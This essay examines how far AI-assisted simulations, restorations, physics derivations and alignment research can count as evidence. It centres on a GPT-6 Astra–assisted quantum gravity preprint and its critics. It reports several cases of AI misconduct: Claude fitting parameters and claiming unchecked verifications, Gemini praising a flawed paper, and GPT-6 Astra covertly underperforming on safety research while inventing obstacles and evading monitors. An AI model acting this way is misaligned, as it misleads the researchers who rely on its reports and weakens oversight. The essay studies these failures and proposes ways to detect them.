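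Andrew began with a map of prize-nominated novels that places books with similar styles and themes close together. He then had a language model write opening chapters. When he gave the model invented author biographies, planning steps and instructions to follow the conventions of prize fiction, its chapters were close to the real novels on the map.

Getting the period right was harder. Telling the model the year was 2005 or 2015 changed little, and the changes that did appear weren't the ones literary scholars discuss. Language from the 1920s was sometimes more openly racist than current models will readily write, so a simulation of that decade also reflects today's safety rules. Andrew has been exploring ways to restrict what the model can draw on, or to give it detailed summaries of a year's news, fashions and publishing.

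He and the study's author have also discussed what would make such a simulation good enough. Checking whether a whole simulated decade shows the kinds of change that happened, such as new styles spreading or a backlash against them, would be a better and stricter test than looking for a single convincing novel. They agree that a simulation can be believable without being accurate, and that this may be enough for trying out ideas. That is sensible as long as nobody later cites the result as a historical finding.

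Calling such a simulation an experiment is misleading. Newton changed what happened to the light when he turned his prism, but Andrew would be removing a novel only from a model of literature, so the result would depend on what the model had learned about how books influence one another. Even deleting the novel from the training text wouldn't remove its influence, because later books that imitated it would still be there. A model trained only on text from before the novel's publication would avoid this problem, but it would have to generate everything that came afterwards.

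Running the simulation many times doesn't correct errors in the model. Suppose a new genre becomes popular in 60 of 100 simulated decades with the novel and in 30 of 100 without it. Running 10,000 of each would reduce the random error in this difference from about 7 percentage points to 0.7. But the model may exaggerate the influence of famous novels because critics write so much about them, and every run would then share the exaggeration.

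Parker's astronomer also depends on assumptions, but she has much better reasons to trust them. Her simulation supports the claim that a planet with a certain mass and orbit would produce the odd orbits. Astronomers have tested the laws behind this claim on many planets and moons, whereas nobody has comparable laws of literary influence. Andrew could start by testing his simulation on real disruptions. If censors kept a novel out of one country for ten years while people in another were reading it, the simulation should reproduce how the two countries' literature differed.

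### When an output can support an argument

Before archaeologists use the restored spout in an argument about trade, they need to know how often the system is right about that kind of pot. The damage in the test should also resemble the real damage. Accuracy on random gaps may be a poor predictor of accuracy on inscriptions from which someone deliberately removed a name.

Researchers who use an AI reconstruction as evidence need to know what the system learned from and what it was told. If it restored a pot's missing spout because other pots from the same town had one, the restoration adds nothing to the evidence that spouts were common there. If it restored the spout because it was told that the town traded with the coast, the restoration adds nothing to the evidence for that trade.

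Researchers who use a restoration as evidence have to account for its uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the pot had the spout. A pot with such a spout has a 90 per cent chance of coming from the coast, and one without it has a 30 per cent chance. The probability that this pot came from the coast is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72 per cent. If someone enters the spout in a database as a fact, the next researcher to use that entry will calculate 90 per cent.

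An AI summary of a restored text can easily omit which letters were restored and how likely each restoration is. Google DeepMind's *Conversing with antiquity* describes a tool that lets historians use Gemini to analyse results from Aeneas and Ithaca in ordinary language, and says that language models must be firmly grounded in evidence to be reliable. AI summaries should therefore include both details.

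The requirements for simulations are stricter. Researchers need separate evidence for the assumptions that produce the result, and should check that the simulation reproduces events its makers didn't use to build it. Until then, they can say what would follow if the assumptions were true, but not what would actually have happened.

Better evidence should also replace a restoration when it becomes available. If someone digs up the other half of the pot, archaeologists should stop using the AI's version as evidence about trade and compare it with the real half to see how accurate it was.

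## Theories that no available observation can test

Archaeologists may one day dig up evidence that tests their theories, but physicists who work on quantum gravity have no such prospect. No planned accelerator comes near the energies at which gravity and quantum mechanics should merge, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Physicists still reject most proposed theories, because a theory can be ruled out without testing it against observations.

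### Checks that need no new data

A theory that contradicts itself is false whatever the world is like. Physicists therefore check, for example, whether a theory's probabilities add up to 1 and whether two observers describing the same event get compatible answers.

Physicists also check whether a new theory agrees with an accepted one under the conditions where the accepted one works. Special relativity gives the energy of a moving object as *mc*² ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). When the speed *v* is far below the speed of light *c*, this energy is very nearly *mc*² + ½*mv*², and the second term is the kinetic energy of Newton's mechanics. If the formula had led to *mv*² instead, physicists could have rejected it without a new experiment. Similarly, a theory of quantum gravity has to reproduce general relativity for planets and stars. This check uses old observations indirectly, since general relativity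 has already passed many tests.

Physicists can also derive the same result in a different way. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger and colleagues used OpenAI's models to study a process involving gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Some physicists had presumed the process could not happen. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, ChatGPT later reproduced the result and proved it with a technique the researchers did not know. ChatGPT may have had the answer beforehand, but that hardly matters if people can check each step of the second proof.

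Checking matters a lot when the steps of a derivation are loose. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles from electron-positron collisions. Claude adjusted parameters so that its plots would match, and reported that it had verified results it had not checked. Its central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system.

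Schwartz then told Claude to run the field's standard checks, such as testing whether the equations reduce to known ones in a simpler limit. Each check took Claude about five minutes and exposed mistakes, but Schwartz had to specify which checks to run. Agreement between models was less reliable, since when Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work, all three missed the same terms in a few places.

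This is good evidence that limit checks catch AI errors with little effort when an expert chooses them. But passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a correct theory always has the right limit and a wrong one has it 30 per cent of the time. Failing the check then rules the theory out, while passing gives a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3 in its favour. If an AI keeps revising the theory until it passes, even that ratio overstates the evidence, because the AI has fitted the theory to the limit.

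### The no-alternatives argument

Some philosophers think a theory can gain support without data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger (2015) examine a common defence of string theory, that physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none. They prove that such a failure can make a theory more probable.

Let *T* be the claim that the theory agrees with all observations in its domain, including future ones. Let *F* be the fact that scientists have found no alternative, and let *Y* be the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative has to fit the same data and satisfy the same theoretical constraints. The argument assumes that *F* bears on *T* only through *Y*, so that:

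**P(T | F) = Σ P(T | Y = i) × P(Y = i | F)**

A failed search for rival theories makes it more probable that the number of rivals, *Y*, is small, and a theory with fewer rivals is more likely to be right. If both of these hold, the difficulty of the problem is independent of *Y*, and nobody was already certain of the value of *Y*, then the failed search (*F*) raises the probability that the theory is right (*T*), so P(*T* | *F*) is greater than P(*T*).

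The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be tiny. Physicists may have found no alternative because the problem is too hard, and the more likely this is, the less we can infer about *Y* from their failure. Dawid therefore also looks at the field's track record. Physicists proposed the Higgs particle in 1964, found no satisfactory alternative, and detected it in 2012, which suggests that they are fairly good at finding alternatives when they exist.

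Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) offers contrary evidence from cases in which scientists failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs. Few physicists in 1850 could have named a serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravity, yet Newton's theory was wrong. Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), objects that the word "confirm" is misleading. Bayesians say that evidence confirms a theory even if it only raises the theory's probability from 1 to 2 per cent, whereas most scientists call a theory confirmed when they can rely on it. Rovelli also works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, so not everyone accepts that string theory has no alternatives.

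An AI can search for alternatives far more widely than people can, but it may search mainly among ideas already in the literature. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a theory has no alternative, a 40 per cent chance that someone could build one from known ideas, and a 40 per cent chance that every alternative needs an idea nobody has had. Suppose also that the theory has a 90 per cent chance of being right in the first case and a 10 per cent chance in each of the others. Its probability before any search is then 26 per cent. The table shows its probability after different searches find no alternative.

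| Search that finds nothing | Chance of missing an alternative built from known ideas | Chance of missing one that needs a new idea | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 90% | 31% |
| AI limited to the literature | 1% | 100% | 36% |
| AI that can also find new ideas | 1% | 10% | 76% |

The literature-bound AI searches known ideas almost perfectly, yet it adds only five percentage points to what people achieve. More searching of the same kind cannot raise the probability above 37 per cent, because it does not affect the last 40 per cent of cases.

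AI has an advantage here because researchers can measure how often it overlooks an alternative, which they can't do for the physicists of 1850. They could ask it for rivals to the familiar law in invented worlds where they know a rival exists. They could also ask a vintage language model, trained only on text from before a certain date, for alternatives to theories that scientists later replaced. Knowing the miss rate would reduce the guesswork in the argument.

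A wide search can also defeat the argument by finding an alternative, but it can be hard to tell whether it has found one. An AI could list 500 rival theories of gravity in an afternoon, but a rival counts only if it is consistent and reproduces what physicists already know, and someone has to check that for each one. Until then, physicists don't know whether the list contains a real alternative, so they can no longer say with much confidence that there are none.

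### A quantum theory of gravity written with GPT-6 Astra

A candidate theory that needed this kind of checking appeared on 25 November 2026. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) claims to turn Einstein's theory of gravity into a quantum theory without first choosing a fixed background spacetime. Chandrasekaran writes in the acknowledgements that several calculations and proofs came out of many months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and that this work used about 400 million tokens. In *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, Faisal (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, and that physicists are split over the 83-page preprint.

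The method is a form of *canonical quantization*, which replaces the quantities in a classical theory with quantum operators. This is hard for gravity because Einstein's equations include constraints, which allow only some combinations of starting conditions. Chandrasekaran solves the constraints first, on surfaces traced by light rays, and quantizes what is left. The basic region is a *causal diamond*, which lies between the light rays leaving one event and those arriving at a later one.

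The preprint's main claims are that the theory gives finite answers where the usual approximations give infinite ones, that a causal diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent quantum states, that black holes have the expected entropy, and that Einstein's equations reappear at low energies.

One of its examples shows how an infinity might be an artefact of approximation. Two gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity, appear and then disappear. Pairs of wavelength number *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on each contribute

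**e^(−2ik/s) ÷ (2s²k²)**

where *s* is the area of the diamond's edge in units set by the strength of gravity. The total is finite because 1/*k*² shrinks quickly. But if someone expands each term in powers of the strength of gravity before adding them up, the third-order part is −*i*/(*s*³*k*), and the sum of 1/*k* grows without limit.

The arithmetic is right, as anyone can check, and it shows that the order of the steps can matter. However, Chandrasekaran chose the phase to make the sum easy, and the example is much simpler than a collision between two gravitons, a well-known case where the usual approximations give infinite answers.

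Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded a day later in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the work looks sound, but says the preprint "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He proposes three checks for any such theory.

The first check is whether the theory gives the right black hole entropy by counting microstates. Physicists believe that a black hole's entropy is its area divided by 4*Għ*, where *G* is the strength of gravity and *ħ* is Planck's constant. The entropy of a gas reflects how many arrangements of its molecules look the same from outside, so a quantum theory of gravity should explain a black hole's entropy by a similar count. Oppenheim says the preprint obtains the area formula from an older mathematical argument without counting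 microstates. The result also relies on a causal diamond having a finite number of states, and Oppenheim says the proof of this assumes an equivalent statement, that a certain sum over states is finite.

The preprint does better on a finer detail, a small correction to the entropy of 106/45 times the logarithm of the area, which the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. A theory can fail this check, since Sen noted that the loop quantum gravity result available at the time seemed to disagree with his. But the correction depends only on how gravity behaves at low energies, so any theory that reduces to general relativity should reproduce it. The right answer had also been in print for more than a decade, so both Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra could have found it.

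Oppenheim next checks *diffeomorphism invariance*, the requirement that the physics must not depend on how anyone labels the points of spacetime. He says the preprint imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms, which is not quite fair. An appendix does list it as the first axiom, but Chandrasekaran then argues that the theory meets all of them. However, that argument relies on the number of states being finite, which an earlier section derived using diffeomorphism invariance, so one gap could undermine several results.

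The last check is whether the theory reduces to general relativity. Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations from the theory's Hamiltonian, the operator that governs how states change over time. Oppenheim objects that the preprint never constructs this operator. The preprint writes the Hamiltonian as the classical energy with an ordering rule applied, and the dispute is over whether this defines an actual operator. The preprint's general proof that its answers are finite depends on the same point, because it assumes that total probability stays constant over time. In any quantum theory where that is true, the sum over intermediate states converges.

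The preprint is also more tentative in its details than in its abstract. It offers "strong evidence" that a causal diamond contains any states at all, and a footnote calls one of the estimates a heuristic. Another footnote leaves for future work whether different starting choices lead to equivalent theories. Oppenheim considers this ambiguity one of the main dangers of canonical quantization, because the order of the operators can change the resulting theory.

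Oppenheim also asked a swarm of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to canonical quantization and check the preprint against each. They listed 21 and judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle with a standard trick, sidesteps 7, assumes away 6 and does not mention the other 7. Oppenheim says he knows the field well enough to be confident that the preprint's claims are not established, but he did not check every detail of the agents' work.

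The count is weaker evidence than Oppenheim's own objections. Sidestepping an obstacle can be legitimate, and splitting one obstacle into three would change the total. AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes. As a control, the same agents could assess a respected human paper on canonical quantization against the same list. If that paper also solved only one of the 21 obstacles, the score would reflect the difficulty of the subject more than the quality of this preprint.

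Both sides have a stake in this dispute. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shared the preprint, and Oppenheim has a rival theory. But Oppenheim objects to particular steps, so other physicists can settle his objections by reading those steps. For now the preprint is best treated as a research programme with some interesting calculations.

A separate derivation would help. Ciambelli and Klinger (2026), in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, also quantize gravity on surfaces traced by light rays and join these surfaces where they meet. According to Chandrasekaran, they treat gravity as small disturbances of a fixed background and leave open whether a well-defined sum over states exists. If their approach eventually produced a finite number of states without assuming it, that would answer one of Oppenheim's main complaints. Agreement on less specific points would add little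 support, because both approaches start from the same classical equations on the same kind of surface.

### GPT-5 and nonlinear quantum mechanics

A year earlier, Oppenheim had criticized another AI-assisted physics paper. The physicist Stephen Hsu had announced the paper, published in *Physics Letters B*, as the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, in this case GPT-5.

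The paper is about whether physicists can make quantum mechanics slightly nonlinear without breaking relativity. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, which means the sum of two solutions is also a solution. In 1990 Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski showed that nonlinear versions allow faster-than-light signals. GPT-5 suggested dividing spacetime into successive moments in different ways and requiring the physics to be the same for each division. This approach produced a criterion for which changes to quantum mechanics are acceptable.

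In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, Oppenheim (2025) at first complained only that the answer had been known for 35 years. On closer inspection, he concluded that the criterion tests for the wrong property. It detects *non-local* changes, in which distant places affect each other directly, and misses a change that is nonlinear but local. A simple test would have revealed this. Researchers can apply any such criterion to a local nonlinear theory, which Gisin and Polchinski's work already rules out, and see whether it detects the nonlinearity.

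A commenter signing as "Steve", evidently Hsu, replied under the post that the new conditions do exclude one recent nonlinear model, and that the question deserves another look using quantum field theory. The reply does not address non-locality, an objection Oppenheim added in an update.

Others disagreed about how bad the paper was. Woit (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, called it nonsense and warned in the comments that only an expert who makes some effort can find the flaws in such papers. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who had not read the paper in detail, replied there that this was harsh. She thinks that most papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics confuse concepts, and that GPT's papers are no worse than average. Even if she is right, this is a poor defence when AI can produce such papers much faster than experts can read them.

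Neither of the AI reviewers, Gemini 3.0 and GPT-5.1, detected that the criterion was about the wrong property. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough and changed its verdict only after Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 pointed out that the paper added nothing new.

### Separating proofs from postulates

Oppenheim says that physics has nothing like Lean, the proof checker that mathematicians use. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) shows how far Lean can go in physics. Its test case is Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten's 1994 result for the exact low-energy behaviour of a *supersymmetric* theory, which is related to the theory of the strong nuclear force but has extra symmetry. Physicists are confident of the result, but nobody can prove it from first principles because nobody has constructed the underlying theory rigorously.

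Seiberg and Witten found that the theory's behaviour follows from the geometry of a family of curves:

**y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴**

Here Λ sets the theory's energy scale and *u* labels its possible lowest-energy states. The curve is singular at *u* = ±Λ², where certain charged particles become massless.

Douglas wrote the physical assumptions as eight named postulates. One is that a singularity occurs where a charged particle becomes massless, and another describes how the theory behaves when its forces are weak. Lean then checked a proof that the strength of the force in the low-energy theory must be the one Seiberg and Witten found, apart from equivalent ways of describing electric and magnetic charge. The proof also uses five classical mathematical theorems that Douglas assumed because Lean's library lacks them. A single command lists every axiom a result depends on, and the physical postulates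 appear in the statement of the theorem, so an assumption can't be hidden in the middle of the argument.

Writing the assumptions this precisely exposed several problems. An early version of one postulate set a certain function equal to a known part plus a series of corrections, but left the corrections so unrestricted that any function would fit. Another required a symmetry to have a form it does not have in this theory. Seiberg and Witten had also assumed exactly two singular points. Douglas found that some of the conditions also allow fourteen, and that ruling this out requires a further symmetry.

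Lean accepts postulates that have no content, so people and AI systems had to look for such faults in other ways. Douglas ran 278 numerical checks with separate software, at a precision of 30 to 40 digits. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 of these checks, but an AI reviewer still found three gaps in it. The checks could show that the numbers were right, but not that the axioms were strong enough to prove the theorem.

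*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) separates three questions about a formal argument in physics: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. A proof checker such as Lean can check only the first. According to the paper, AI is better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions, so it is weakest where Lean helps least.

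The first question is still worth answering. Krippendorf and colleagues mention a widely cited 2006 paper that gave a condition for the stability of a model with two Higgs fields. When someone formalized it, the condition turned out to miss some borderline cases. A Lean version of Chandrasekaran's argument would show whether the finite number of states is a conclusion or an assumption. Writing it would probably take a lot of work, since someone would first have to define the quantum theory precisely enough to state the theorem, and that definition is part of what Oppenheim says is missing.

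Lean does not validate the physical postulates. Physicists trust them for the Seiberg–Witten solution largely because three different calculations of the same quantity agree. One starts from weak forces, another adds up contributions called instantons, and the third uses the curve. Douglas acknowledges that nobody has shown that the full theory exists. Even a complete proof would concern a theory that does not describe the particles physicists have observed. Chandrasekaran's theory is meant to describe the real world, so a formal proof of its results would leave much more to establish.

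### AI systems that do not exist yet

Researchers in *AI alignment*, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar problem. Much of their work concerns systems more capable than any that exist. An AI that behaves well while people can still overrule it might behave differently once they can't, and nobody can safely run an experiment to find out.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between empirical and conceptual alignment research. An empirical researcher might train a model to have a hidden bad habit and test whether a new method detects it. Others can repeat the experiment and count how often the method succeeds. A conceptual researcher might work out which dangers to expect from a much more capable system, or whether an argument that such a system is safe holds up. People mostly have to judge conceptual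 work by thinking about the arguments, and experts often disagree, as they do in philosophy.

AI can automate the empirical work with less risk, because people can evaluate the results much as they do in other sciences. Carlsmith hopes this will also help with the conceptual work. For example, researchers could train models on tasks that people can check, then test how the models behave on tasks that people can't.

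The checks from physics partly carry over. A theory about future AI systems should be consistent and should describe today's systems correctly. It can also make predictions that researchers can soon test, which a theory of quantum gravity can rarely do. If a theory predicts that more capable models will hide their mistakes more often, researchers can register that prediction and test it when a company releases the next model a few months later. But a theory that is right about the next five models may still fail for a system that people can no longer control.

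Asking the AI whether it has done the work properly is not an adequate check. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model that helped with the gravity preprint, sometimes underperformed on safety research without saying so. Staff saw it drop working solutions and claim obstacles that did not exist.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the first case and about 16 per cent in the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during the part of training that rewards successful results, but the company did not find the exact cause.

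The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Nothing in the report suggests that the model held back on theoretical physics, where it would have less reason for such doubts. Schwartz's experience with Claude shows that a model can also give a false account of its work because it produces the result the user seems to want.

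OpenAI detected the gap because the tasks had graded items and the company could compare results on the same work described in two ways. Conceptual research has no graded items. If an AI reviews an argument that a future system will be safe and leaves out the most serious objection, the review may look as thorough as an honest one, and the AI's assurance that it tried hard is almost no evidence that it did.

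Researchers can recreate part of OpenAI's comparison by planting mistakes in safety arguments. They could insert a serious mistake into 50 of 100 arguments and have an AI review all 100 twice, once described as safety research and once as an exercise in logic. If it finds 40 of the mistakes under one description and 25 under the other, they know that its reviews depend on more than its ability. The test covers only mistakes that people already know how to make and recognize, so an AI could pass it and still overlook or keep quiet about a mistake that nobody has thought of.
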